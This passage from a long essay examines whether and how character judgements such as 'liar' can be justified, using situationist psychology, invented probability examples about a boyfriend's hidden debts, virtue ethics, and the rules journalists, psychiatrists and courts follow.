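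Nobody seems to have directly repeated the seminary experiment on a large scale. Related studies of time pressure have conflicting results. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites past research in which people short of time helped less. *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion on young children’s helping* describes contradictory results in adults, and in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* people under high time pressure chose to help more often than those under none. But having to decide quickly isn't the same as being late for someone, so these results neither confirm nor refute the original.

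Alice Isen and Paula Levin's experiment (1972) has the worst replication record. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones, and a woman then dropped her papers in front of each caller. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who had not. Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) tried to repeat this and found no such effect. The dime result is therefore unreliable, though the broader idea that good moods make people more helpful has better support.

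Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have held up best. In a well-known version from the 1960s, 26 of 40 participants obeyed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger apparent electric shocks, all the way to 450 volts. Ethical rules now prevent a full repeat, so Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts, when the victim first demands to be let out. He found that 70% were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% at that point in Milgram's version. Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 90% of 80 Polish participants went to the end of a similarly shortened version. The main doubt is whether participants believed the shocks were real. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed Milgram's records and found that those who did were more likely to disobey.

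These experiments show that a situation can change how many people help or obey. Even a perfect replication would not show whether the same people would help again a week later, because the experiments observed each person only once. The one student who helped while late may have been unusually kind, or he may not have believed that he was late.

The situation did not predict behaviour much better than traits did. In the seminary experiment, being in a hurry correlated with failing to help at 0.37, about the same as the trait correlations that Mischel had thought embarrassingly low. David Funder and Daniel Ozer made this comparison in 1983 for several famous experiments, including Milgram's, and got similar figures. An observer can't predict a single act with much confidence from either a person's character or the situation.

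### How far do acquaintances agree?

Friends and relatives have seen someone on many occasions, so their opinions reflect a kind of average. If moral character were an illusion, they would have little reason to agree about it. In *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014) had students and other adults rate themselves on six moral traits, and had people who knew them rate them on the same traits. People's self-ratings agreed with the ratings others gave them, and those others agreed with one another. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character*, pairs who knew each other well showed moderately high agreement about honesty and proneness to guilt. They tended to assume that the other person was as moral as they were, but they still agreed after the researchers allowed for this.

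Agreement is sometimes weaker. *Influence of peers' actual appraisals on moral self-representations of Chinese adolescents* compared adolescents' moral self-ratings with their peers' ratings of them and found an overall correlation of only 0.24. The self-ratings correlated at 0.73 with what the adolescents believed their peers thought of them, so they were largely unaware of the disagreement.

Acquaintances can also agree about someone's character and be wrong, because they swap stories and may all know the person from the same office. According to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self view reputation and shared perceptions*, Victoria Pringle and colleagues therefore separate three parts of an impression: what the person and others both see, what only the person sees, and what only others see. What only others see is the person's reputation, which may or may not be deserved.

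This evidence gives the girlfriend reason both to trust her judgement of her boyfriend and to doubt it. She has watched him for years, and her distrust may rest on far more than the one debt she mentions. But she has mostly seen him at home, and these researchers often had several informants rather than one.

### The hidden debt in numbers

An invented example shows how much a known lie should change an estimate of someone's character. Suppose that 1,000 out of 10,000 men (10%) are habitual liars, who lie half the time when tempted, and that the other 9,000 lie a tenth of the time when tempted. The table tracks the men who lie every time they are tempted.

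| Tempting occasions, with a lie on each | Habitual liars left | Other men left | Chance that a man still in the group is a habitual liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 500 | 900 | 500 / 1,400 = 36% |
| 2 | 250 | 90 | 250 / 340 = 74% |
| 3 | 125 | 9 | 125 / 134 = 93% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds, as in the earlier example of concealment and disclosure. The odds that a man is a habitual liar start at 1 to 9, and each lie multiplies them by 5 (0.5 / 0.1). After one lie they are 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Each honest occasion multiplies the odds by about 0.56 (0.5 / 0.9), so three honest occasions slightly more than cancel one lie.

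All of this assumes that the lie is a known fact. Often there is only a report of one, and reports can be wrong. Suppose that each man's partner reports 90% of his real lies, but also wrongly reports a lie on 20% of the occasions when he was honest. After one tempting occasion:

- The 1,000 habitual liars tell 500 lies, and their partners report 450 of them. The partners also wrongly report 100 of the 500 honest occasions, which makes 550 reports.
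- The 9,000 other men tell 900 lies, and their partners report 810 of them. The partners also wrongly report 1,620 of the 8,100 honest occasions, which makes 2,430 reports.
- The chance that a man whose partner reports a lie is a habitual liar is 550 / (550 + 2,430), or 18%.

One report therefore raises the estimate from 10% to 18%, whereas a known lie would raise it to 36%. The difference is entirely due to false reports. If partners never reported a lie that hadn't happened, one report would raise the estimate to 36%, even though they still missed a tenth of the real lies. If they made false reports on 5% of honest occasions, one report would raise it to 28%.

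Three reports would bring the estimate to 48% if the partner's mistakes were independent. Such mistakes rarely are, because someone who has misread her boyfriend once, or is furious with him, may misread him again in the same way. A letter from the lender or his own admission is stronger evidence than another report from her, because it can confirm that he lied.

The lies may also depend on one another. After hiding a loan, the boyfriend may have to lie about the missing money and then about the letter from the bank. Suppose that, after the first lie, a habitual liar would tell each of these cover-up lies 95% of the time and another man 80% of the time. Each cover-up then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, so the three lies together raise the probability that he is a habitual liar to 44% instead of 93%. If both men would always cover up, the estimate would stay at 36%,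 where the first lie put it.

Pressure can also be the shared cause of several lies. If he was about to lose his job, ordinary men in that position might lie on 40% of tempting occasions, while habitual liars still lie on 50%. Each lie would then multiply the odds that he is a habitual liar by only 1.25, and three lies would raise the estimate from 10% to 18%, no more than one doubtful report did. A lie to his sister in a calmer year, about something other than money, would still multiply the odds by five.

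## Does ethics need judgements of character?

A woman deciding whether to trust her boyfriend can use an estimate of his honesty to predict how he will behave. Many philosophers think judgements of character also matter because nobody can fully assess an act without some view of the person who did it. Others think that morality doesn't need such judgements, or that most of them are false.

### The case for judging character

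For Aristotle, a virtue such as honesty is a state of character that people acquire by practice and don't easily lose. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that someone acts virtuously only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a firm character. A man who tells his girlfriend about a debt because the lender is about to write to her does what an honest man would do, but he doesn't choose it for its own sake.

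According to Rosalind Hursthouse and Glen Pettigrove's *Virtue Ethics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), an honest person treats the fact that something would be a lie as a strong reason not to say it, prefers honest friends, and is upset when people close to her deceive someone. A record of truthful statements can't show all this, since someone who is only afraid of being caught could have the same record. Hursthouse and Pettigrove therefore call it "reckless" to credit someone with a virtue because of one act, or even several similar ones, especially without knowing the person's reasons.

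Aristotle says a man can steal without being a thief, or commit adultery without being an adulterer, if he acts from passion rather than deliberate choice. By that standard, a boyfriend who panicked and lied about a debt acted badly but may not be a liar.

David Hume gave the best-known argument that blame depends on character. He wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that acts are "temporary and perishing", and argued that an act can't count against a person once it is over unless it came from something lasting in him. Hume thought ordinary practice supported this, because people blame hasty acts less than planned ones and forgive wrongdoers who have truly reformed. On his view, someone who blames the boyfriend for hiding the debt is blaming him for whatever lasting quality led him to hide it.

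Hume's view explains forgiveness well, but it has trouble with bad acts that are out of character. A bookkeeper who has been honest for thirty years and then plans and carries out a single theft seems fully to blame for it. A follower of Hume could reply that the theft still came from something in her, namely greed. But greed can pass in a week, and if a passing motive is enough for blame, blame doesn't require a lasting trait.

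Thomas Hurka makes the same point with two cases, which Luvisotto and Roessler discuss in *Virtue, character, and moral responsibility*. Someone who sees a man kick a dog for fun calls the act vicious without asking whether he would do it again. And a military committee wouldn't refuse a medal to a soldier who threw himself on a grenade because it couldn't tell whether he was usually brave. Luvisotto and Roessler accept both cases, but argue that a single act still reveals something, though not everything, about a person's values. They add that the committee would sound very odd if it awarded the medal while officially stating that it was not judging the soldier himself.

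The oddity may come from the ceremony, because people often criticise an act without criticising the person. "That was cruel, and it isn't like you" is a normal thing to tell a friend. Still, Luvisotto and Roessler are right that a deliberate act shows what someone was willing to do on that occasion, which is a fact about the person, though a much narrower one than a trait.

### Defining right action by a virtuous person

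Hursthouse's *On Virtue Ethics* (1999) gives character a more basic role. She proposes that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. Applying this to the hidden debt means asking what an honest and considerate man would have done in the boyfriend's position. He would have told her about the debt, so hiding it was wrong.

The virtuous man in this reasoning is imaginary, and the reasoning doesn't depend on the boyfriend's own character. Someone can conclude that the boyfriend acted dishonestly without judging whether he is a dishonest person. Hursthouse's definition therefore supports judgements of acts, but judging an actual person's character requires separate evidence.

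Michael Slote's version of virtue ethics comes closer to requiring a judgement of character, because he makes the rightness of an act depend on the person's actual motives. But identifying the motive behind an act does not require judging a lasting trait. Slote also has difficulty separating the rightness of an act from the quality of its motive. A man who repays a debt only to impress his girlfriend, for example, seems to do the right thing for a poor reason. Linda Zagzebski avoids this problem by asking, as Hursthouse does, what a virtuously motivated person would do.

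### The situationist argument

Gilbert Harman in 1999 and John Doris in several works argued that most people lack the traits that Aristotle described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), written by Christian Miller, sets out their reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. If most people had virtues such as compassion, or vices such as cruelty, careful observation would find them behaving accordingly across very different situations.
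2. Careful observation doesn't find this.
3. Most people therefore lack these virtues and vices.
4. Aristotelian virtue ethics assumes that most people have them, so it depends on a false psychology.

Harman and Doris were struck more by how little it took to change people's behaviour than by how badly people behaved. In a 1969 experiment, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% tried to help, compared with 7% of those sitting beside a stranger who did nothing. Harman and Doris reasoned that a compassionate person would try to help even if a stranger beside them did nothing.

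Doris and Harman didn't deny that behaviour can be stable. Doris's *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998) accepts that people often act the same way when a situation recurs, and his later book allows for a few truly virtuous people. Harman went further and suggested that there may be no such thing as character. He thought that people believe in it because of the fundamental attribution error, a bias towards seeing traits. Clarke's *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* replies that the laboratory effects may not be common in everyday judgement and that they can be explained in other ways. Even if Clarke is wrong, the bias would only make people's reports of traits unreliable, not show that traits don't exist.

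### What should a virtue lead us to expect?

Whether virtuous people would behave consistently depends on what counts as consistent. In *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, Doris proposes that when a situation calls for a trait, someone who has it will act accordingly with a probability markedly above chance. Only situations in which many people would act otherwise really test whether someone has the trait.

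Doris also allows that some traits may require more consistency than others. A person may have to be loyal nearly always to count as loyal, but someone who loses his nerve only now and then may still count as a coward.

Rachana Kamtekar objected in 2004 that this is a poor picture of virtue. As Aristotle understood it, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately in thought, feeling and action, guided by good judgement about how to live. Someone with such a disposition may look inconsistent to an observer who doesn't know her values. Suppose a woman gives her boss unwelcome figures on Monday and on Tuesday refuses to explain why a colleague is absent. A psychologist scoring her for openness would find her inconsistent, although on both days she acted on her view of what her boss was entitled to know.

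Doris argues that moral perception may be as unreliable as behaviour, which challenges those who treat virtue mainly as a way of seeing situations. Some of the hurried seminary students may have passed the groaning man because they didn't notice that he needed help. Doris adds that no one would want an epitaph that praised their moral perception but admitted that their behaviour was average.

Kamtekar's reply also carries a risk, because an ingenious observer can find some outlook that makes almost any series of acts consistent, and a trait identified this way can't be used to predict anything. Her point is a good reason to ask what a person was trying to do before calling him inconsistent. But to support a claim about his character, the observer would have to say in advance what he values and how he will therefore act.

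### Did the experiments test character?

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the experimental results but denies that they measured character traits. He makes three complaints, which the following examples illustrate:

- The experimenters ignored how participants understood the situation. A child who pockets a coin from an empty table may believe that finders are keepers, and so may not think of it as stealing.
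- Some of the behaviour had little to do with the trait. Helping a stranger to pick up papers is kind, but walking past is hardly proof of a cold heart.
- Virtue is a matter of responding well. A child who lies to save a friend from an unfair punishment may be acting from loyalty, yet a simple count would record only the lie.

In *Character, consistency, and classification*, Webber (2006) argues that Doris and Sreenivasan were partly talking past each other. Both wrote about "cross-situational consistency" without defining it, and Sreenivasan focused on an experiment structured differently from those Doris used.

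In 2005, John Sabini and Maury Silver suggested another explanation, that people who fail to help when a stranger beside them does nothing are afraid of embarrassing themselves and don't realise how powerful that fear is. If so, behaviour does have causes inside the person. But someone who helps only when he is in no danger of looking foolish isn't compassionate in Aristotle's sense, so this explanation supports the existence of traits but not of virtues.

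Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to bystanders. Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. However, most bystanders did nothing. There were about 16 bystanders per incident on average, and fewer than 4 of them intervened.

The objections to particular experiments don't do much to weaken the general claim that people behave inconsistently. The best evidence for it is the low correlations between different kinds of honest or conscientious behaviour, which don't depend on the famous studies of helping. *Virtue ethics and situationism* (Bock, 2025) also describes the challenge to virtue ethics as unanswered.

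### If people aren't virtuous, what are they?

Many Aristotelians accept that most people lack the virtues and deny that their theory assumed otherwise. Aristotle himself thought that most people avoid wrongdoing from fear of the penalties. This reply defends virtue ethics as an account of how to live, but Doris objects that it also makes the theory less useful, since much of its appeal lay in describing people as they are. Nor does the reply help anyone who wants to call an acquaintance honest, because if virtue is rare, that judgement will usually be false when "honest" means fully virtuous.

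Miller thinks that vices are rare too, and that most people have mixed traits, which are broad and lasting but neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. Someone with a mixed trait for helping might help when she feels guilty or is in a good mood, and hold back when she fears embarrassment. Her behaviour looks erratic, but the dispositions that produce it are stable and differ from person to person.

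Miller's *how little we know about character*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes an experiment that fits this picture. Lisa Shu and colleagues (2011) paid people 50 cents for each correct answer on a 20-problem test. Those who couldn't cheat averaged 8 correct answers, while those who could cheat undetected claimed an average of 13.22. On average, the second group took less than half of the extra money available, so most of them may have wanted to gain something while still thinking of themselves as honest. The averages can't confirm this, since they would be the same if some people claimed full marks and the rest were honest.

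If Miller is right, most everyday judgements of character, flattering or not, are mistaken. Westra argues in *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* that such widespread error should be detectable. He imagines doctors who know of only two viruses, both rare, and face an outbreak of an unknown third that shares a symptom with each. Different doctors would give the same patient different diagnoses. Similarly, if people had only the concepts "kind" and "cruel" for neighbours who are neither, they should constantly disagree about who is which.

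But acquaintances agree fairly well about a person's character, as the previous section described, and their ratings also predict how fairly that person divides money in experimental games. Westra adds that most studies of helping involve strangers, whereas people usually judge compassion by how someone treats friends, family and colleagues.

This agreement is good evidence that people notice real differences. But acquaintances could agree that Anna is more honest than Ben even if both have mixed traits and neither meets the standard for honesty. So the agreement supports comparisons, such as "he is less open about money than most people I know", better than judgements such as "he is honest" or "he is dishonest".

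Westra's point about strangers also limits what people can claim about someone's character. Someone who is reliably honest with his friends may count as honest by everyday standards and still cheat an insurance company, in which case a friend's praise is a poor guide for the insurer.

### Which judgements survive?

Character judgements range from narrow to very broad, and the broader ones assume more.

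| Judgement | What has to be true | How well the debate leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| "He hides debts from his partners." (local trait) | He does the same thing when the same situation recurs | Doris, Harman and Miller can all accept it |
| "He is truthful unless he is ashamed." (mixed trait) | One lasting disposition explains good and bad conduct in many settings | Possible, but the observer must know his motives |
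| "He is dishonest." (broad vice) | He deceives people in many different settings | Needs unusually wide evidence |
| "He is a bad person." (overall verdict) | His vices outweigh or exclude his virtues | Has the least support |

"He is a bad person" is the hardest judgement of character to support because it usually assumes that bad traits go together. Aristotle thought that nobody could fully possess one virtue without the others. Doris thinks instead that most people's traits vary with the setting, so someone can be honest in one and dishonest in another. Hursthouse and Pettigrove also allow that someone who is generally honest and kind may be a snob who is less kind to strangers whose accents they look down on. A user who asks "am I a bad person?" is asking for this kind of judgement.

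Mixed traits are easiest to express as conditionals. In a standard example, Walter Mischel and his colleagues described each child at a summer camp by what he did in particular circumstances, such as when another child teased him or an adult warned him. Two situations are alike if they mean the same thing to the person. A man may hide a debt from his girlfriend and a failed exam from his parents because he is ashamed both times, so a conditional about money alone would leave out the exam.

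Doris would stop describing people with terms such as "good person" and "honest", but would still describe acts with words such as "courageous". He also thinks that confidence in one's own character is dangerous. When Stanley Milgram asked people to predict the strongest shock they would give in his obedience experiment, their average answer was about 150 volts and nobody expected to pass 300. Participants in one version of the experiment reached 360 volts on average. Doris imagines a married woman whose colleague, after a long flirtation, invites her to dinner while her spouse is away. He thinks she may accept if she trusts her own fidelity, but will stay at home if she knows how much situations affect behaviour.

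### Can a belief wrong someone?

A judgement can have enough evidence behind it and still seem unfair to the person judged. In *Doxastic Wronging* (2019), Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder argue that we can wrong people by what we believe about them. In their example, a recovering alcoholic who is eight months sober drinks nothing at a reception, but another guest spills wine on his sleeve. His wife smells it when he comes home, and he sees in her face that she thinks he has been drinking. Basu and Schroeder think she has wronged him by believing this, even if she says nothing and treats him no differently.

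One objection is that people can't choose what to believe. This isn't decisive, because people can't choose to feel contempt either, and others still criticise them for it. A more serious objection is that the wife followed her evidence. She knows her husband's history and can smell wine, so it is hard to see what else she should have believed. Basu and Schroeder reply that a belief needs more evidence when it would wrong someone if it were false. By that standard, she should have suspended judgement until she had asked him.

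In *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing*, David Enoch and Levi Spectre deny that beliefs can wrong people. Critics like them can instead find fault with how the wife came to her belief. She failed to ask a simple question, and perhaps she had been watching for a relapse. Their account also deals more easily with beliefs that are unflattering but true. A man who has lied to his partner for six years has no grounds for complaint if she concludes that he lies to her, and she may need to believe it to protect herself.

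Most of the husband's complaint does seem to be about careless inquiry, and it is still disputed whether he would have any complaint if the inquiry had been careful. An assistant's answer raises a simpler issue because it is a statement to somebody else, and a false accusation can wrong the boyfriend whether or not a private belief can.

### Who has the standing to blame?

People often reject criticism without denying that it is true. "You do it yourself" and "it's none of your business" challenge the critic's right to blame, which philosophers call standing. G. A. Cohen argued in *Casting the First Stone* (2006) that a critic can lose this right by having done the same thing or helped to bring about the wrong he criticises. R. Jay Wallace explains the hypocrite's loss of standing in terms of equality, because a hypocrite holds other people to a standard he exempts himself from. Patrick Todd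 explains it by the hypocrite's lack of commitment to the value he appeals to.

Macalester Bell doubts that standing matters so much. In *The Standing to Blame: A Critique* (2013), she argues that a hypocrite's blame can still be fitting and useful. The wrongdoer might learn from it, and his victim might be glad that somebody spoke up. Her argument works best against the idea that hypocrites must keep quiet, but it still seems that they should deal with their own conduct as well.

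It is unclear whether an assistant could meet the usual conditions:

- **Its own conduct.** If the same assistant helped the boyfriend to write a misleading message about his money, it has contributed to the deception that it would be condemning.
- **Whose business it is.** The girlfriend has invited the assistant to comment on her relationship, which answers the charge of meddling as far as she is concerned. The boyfriend has not invited it.
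- **Commitment.** On Todd's account, a model would have to be committed to honesty, and not only produce sentences in favour of it. Nobody has an agreed test for that.

People also usually expect a response when they blame someone. When the girlfriend blames her boyfriend, he can explain himself or apologise, and she can forgive him. He owes the assistant no apology, and it can't forgive him on her behalf. This suggests that the assistant's blame would add little to hers. It doesn't prove that an assistant cannot blame anyone, because people blame tyrants who died centuries ago without expecting an answer.

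Describing someone requires evidence, but not the moral standing to condemn them. A drunk man can truthfully report that another man is drunk. An assistant can likewise say that the boyfriend has hidden debts three times and will probably hide another under the same pressure. It can also call the concealment wrong without blaming him, since a person may do wrong and have a good excuse. A word such as "liar" is harder to use without blame because it both describes and condemns. An assistant that lacked the standing to condemn him could still tell the girlfriend most of what she needs to know.

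### Is charity a virtue or a bias?

Judging charitably means preferring the kindest interpretation the facts allow. Julia Driver uses Jane Bennet, in Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, as an example of someone whose goodness includes a tendency to overlook people's faults. Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that friendship requires something similar. Good friends who hear a damaging story about each other look harder for an innocent explanation and are slower to conclude that the other has a bad character. Stroud accepts that this can conflict with ordinary standards for weighing evidence.

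Looking harder is easy to defend because it produces more evidence, and may uncover the lender's letter as well as an excuse. Believing better of someone than the evidence supports is a bias, even if an attractive one, and it may harm somebody else. A stranger who assures the girlfriend that there must be an innocent explanation loses nothing, but she may go on lending her boyfriend money. The assurance may also be uncharitable to her, if it implies that she exaggerated.

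There is a way to be charitable without distorting one's beliefs, which is to keep the estimate accurate and set a high bar for speaking. Suppose that calling an honest man a liar is four times as bad as failing to call a liar one. If p is the probability that he is a habitual liar, the expected cost of speaking is 4(1 − p) and the expected cost of silence is p. Speaking is better only when

p > 4(1 − p), which means p > 0.8

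In the earlier invented example, one known lie raised the probability to 36% and three independent ones raised it to 93%, so only the man with three lies meets this threshold. The factor of four is a moral choice, and it should be smaller if silence would leave the girlfriend exposed to serious harm.

### Judging agents in theories about acts

Kantian and consequentialist ethics begin with acts but also concern the people who do them. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a good reputation is profitable. He does what duty requires, but his conduct has no moral worth because duty isn't his motive. Customers can't tell from his prices what principle he acts on. Kant thought that even the shopkeeper couldn't be certain, since self-interest may influence him without his noticing.

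A Kantian can therefore be much more confident that an act was wrong than that the person has a bad will. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant also holds that even a vicious man is owed some respect as a human being, and that it is wrong to enjoy spreading damaging stories about people, including true ones. This rules out gossip about the boyfriend, but his girlfriend isn't gossiping when she asks whether she can rely on him.

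John Stuart Mill separates judgements of acts from judgements of character. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he writes that saving a drowning person is right whether the rescuer acts from duty or hopes for a reward, though the motive makes a great difference to what we think of the rescuer. Later consequentialists such as Driver define a virtue as a trait that generally produces good results, so a good trait can sometimes lead to a wrong act. In an example of Derek Parfit's, a mother gives her own child a small benefit when she could have given a stranger a much larger one. She acts wrongly by consequentialist standards, but she acts from love for her child, and it would be worse if she lost that love.

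Consequentialists treat praise and blame as acts like any other. Henry Sidgwick therefore concluded in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that whether to praise or blame someone depends on the effects of doing so, and not only on what he deserves. It may be right to tell the girlfriend that her boyfriend habitually lies about money, because she is about to sign a joint mortgage, but wrong to tell his colleagues. The same reasoning counts against calling him honest in the hope that he will live up to it, because she asked in order to decide whether to sign, and she could lose the house if she relied on false praise.

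## How do reporters, psychiatrists and courts handle character?

Reporters, psychiatrists and judges often deal with people who have behaved badly, and their professions have written rules about how far they may go in judging those people. Most of these rules let them describe what someone did but restrict claims about what the person is like. Some of the reasons for these restrictions have little to do with whether the claims would be true.

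### "Racist" in the AP Stylebook

Most newsrooms can't afford to write their own style manual, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2019), so the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, influences reporters well beyond its own staff. In new guidance on race in March 2019, AP advised reporters to generally "avoid using racist or any other label as a noun for a person" and to describe the person's words or actions instead (Missouri State University, *Associated Press updates*, 2019). AP's reason, quoted by Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, is that a whole person is much harder to match to a definition than a single statement or action. The wording may have changed since, because the 2026 edition has updated entries on race-related coverage (Masthead, *New Associated Press Stylebook released*, 2026).

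AP also wants reporters to be blunter about acts. According to The Journalist's Resource, they shouldn't write "racially charged" or "racially tinged" when "racist" is accurate, and they can decide whether a remark was racist without knowing why someone made it. A reporter who follows this advice can quote a senator's comment and call it racist without judging the senator's character.

Some critics think even that goes too far. One, writing in the Washington Examiner, argued that readers should decide what is racist, and asked how reporters would treat a bill to curb affirmative action. This is a fair worry where people disagree about what racism is, though the critic accepted that an open defence of white supremacy is easy to classify.

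The rule on persons has the opposite weakness, because it could lead reporters to describe a politician who has made racist remarks for thirty years in much the same way as one who made a single remark. AP's approach leaves some room for such cases. Kutztown University's *KU Style Guide*, which follows the AP entry closely, has staff consult senior managers and colleagues from diverse backgrounds when the description may fit a person.

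### "Lie" and what a reporter can know

Reporters who avoid "liar" must still decide whether to call a statement a lie, which depends on what the speaker believed. In January 2017 Mary Louise Kelly of NPR, the American public radio network, explained on air why she hadn't called a false statement by Donald Trump a lie. She cited the dictionary definition, which includes an intent to deceive, and said she couldn't see into his head. Michael Oreskes, NPR's head of news, added that the word pushes some listeners away, which would be a reason to avoid it even if NPR were certain that Trump had lied.

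The New York Times used "lie" in a headline that same month, about Trump's claim that millions of illegal votes had cost him the popular vote. Its executive editor, Dean Baquet, had already defended using the word for Trump's claim that Barack Obama was born abroad. Baquet agreed that a lie requires knowing that the statement is false, but he thought "falsehood" too weak for a claim Trump had kept up for years. Glenn Kessler, who wrote The Washington Post's Fact Checker column, waited for more direct evidence. He first called a Trump statement a lie in August 2018, after Trump's former lawyer pleaded guilty over hush-money payments that Trump had denied knowing about.

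Critics of NPR's caution say it leads to euphemism. The phrase "unsupported claim" may suggest that support could still turn up. A reporter who sets a false claim beside a denial without comment can also make a settled question look open, which critics call false balance. Calling the statement "false" often avoids both problems without making a claim about the speaker's intent.

### "Terrorist" at the BBC and Reuters

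According to the BBC's editorial guidelines, the word "terrorist" can be "a barrier rather than an aid to understanding". BBC journalists prefer words such as "bomber", "gunman" and "kidnapper", which describe what each person did. Reuters goes further. Under its handbook, journalists don't call any specific person, group or event terrorist unless they attribute the word to someone. Both organisations let journalists quote others who use the word.

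Their main reason is to stay impartial between sides that disagree about who should be called a terrorist. When a Canadian newspaper chain inserted "terrorist" into Reuters stories in 2004, David Schlesinger, then the agency's global managing editor, objected partly because the changes could also endanger its reporters in conflict zones.

The BBC's policy drew its heaviest criticism after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023. British ministers and Jewish organisations argued that avoiding the word "terrorist" understated deliberate attacks on civilians. Many people also heard "militants" as an excuse rather than a neutral term. The BBC kept its policy but stopped using "militants" as its default description of Hamas, and it often mentions that the British government bans Hamas as a terrorist organisation.

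### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have no reporters, so their rules depend on what others have published. Under the policy on living persons, editors must immediately remove contentious material that lacks a good source, whether critical or flattering. They adopted the policy after a hoax article linked the journalist John Seigenthaler to the Kennedy assassinations and stayed online for about four months in 2005.

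A separate style rule covers value-laden labels such as "racist" and "terrorist". Editors should use them only when reliable sources widely apply them to the subject, and should then attribute them in the text. This is close to the report-only policy for assistants. The main criticism is that it leaves the judgement to whoever decides which sources are reliable, so their slant can carry over into the article. Attribution can also repeat an accusation without testing it, as in "critics have called him a racist". The method doesn't work for most private people, such as a user's boyfriend, because nothing has been published about them.

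### The Goldwater Rule

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said no, 657 said yes and 571 said they didn't know enough. *Fact* put the figure 1,189 on its cover, although this was fewer than one in ten of those asked. It also printed comments in which psychiatrists called him paranoid or compared him to Hitler. Few, if any, of the psychiatrists had examined him. Goldwater sued for libel and won $75,000 in punitive damages.

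The American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater Rule in 1973. Psychiatrists may explain psychiatric issues in general, but "it is unethical for a psychiatrist to offer a professional opinion" on a public figure without an examination and proper authorisation. In 2017 the association's ethics committee clarified that the rule covers professional opinions about someone's behaviour or speech as well as diagnoses. The committee reasoned that diagnosing someone from a distance departs from proper method, damages the profession, lacks the person's consent and stigmatises patients. It exempted some work done without an interview, such as court-authorised assessments from records.

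The strongest challenge came from *The Dangerous Case of Donald Trump* (2017), a collection edited by the psychiatrist Bandy Lee. Several contributors claimed a duty to warn the public, drawing on *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient threatens. The association replied that this duty arises from treating a patient. The reply is persuasive for *Tarasoff*, where the therapist knew something the victim didn't. Psychiatrists watching a president on television have no such private information, though they may understand what they see better than other viewers do.

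Lee and others also argued that they were assessing danger, not diagnosing an illness. That distinction matters for an assistant too, because a warning that "he may hurt you" can be urgent even when nobody knows what disorder or vice, if any, explains his behaviour.

Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam (2018) argued against requiring an examination, because interviews are less accurate than the rule implies, and public records and reports from people who know someone well can be better evidence. If they are right, it matters less that an assistant hasn't interviewed the boyfriend than that it has no other evidence about him.

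### Character evidence in court

Under Rule 404 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, lawyers can't use a person's character to prove that the person acted "in accordance with the character" on a particular occasion. They also can't use past wrongs to establish that character and then make the same inference. If the boyfriend were on trial for leaving a loan off a mortgage application, the prosecutor couldn't argue that he hid a credit card from his last partner, is therefore dishonest, and therefore hid the loan on purpose.

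American courts restrict evidence of a defendant's bad character, though they consider it relevant. In *Michelson v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court explained that it tends to "weigh too much with the jury". Jurors may convict a man with a bad past on weak evidence, and a defendant can't prepare to answer for everything he has ever done.

The exceptions are wide:

- A defendant may offer evidence of his own good character, and the prosecutor may then answer it.
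- Past acts may prove something else, such as motive, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. If the boyfriend says he simply forgot the loan, the hidden credit card may come in after all.
- Lawyers may attack a witness's character for truthfulness.
- In cases of sexual assault and child molestation, courts may admit evidence of similar past offences.
- Courts hear character evidence when character is itself at issue, as when a newspaper defends calling someone a thief.

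After a conviction, judges may also consider character when they choose a sentence.

Critics say that the exception for other purposes often allows the inference that the rule forbids. The boyfriend's past hidden debts make it less likely that he forgot this one, largely because they suggest that he tends to hide debts. In *United States v. Gomez* (2014), a federal appeals court tried to prevent this by requiring prosecutors to show how past acts prove their point without relying on such a tendency.

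In England, by contrast, the Criminal Justice Act 2003 lets prosecutors use past misconduct to show that a defendant tends to commit offences of the kind charged, or tends to be untruthful, if the judge considers it fair. In *R v Hanson* (2005), the Court of Appeal set no minimum number of past offences but warned that a single conviction will often not show such a tendency. It also held that a past offence doesn't show untruthfulness merely because it was a crime. For example, a man who punched someone in a pub and admitted it hasn't shown that he lies. English judges thus ask whether a person's record supports the particular trait alleged, much as a careful assistant would.

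### When "liar" becomes a statement of fact

Defamation law restricts false statements that damage someone's reputation. In the leading American case on opinion, *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990), a newspaper columnist wrote that a high-school wrestling coach had lied under oath about a brawl at a match. The newspaper argued that this was opinion, but the Supreme Court held that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it if it implies a fact that can be proved false. The Court's example was "In my opinion John Jones is a liar", which implies that the speaker knows of something untrue that Jones said.

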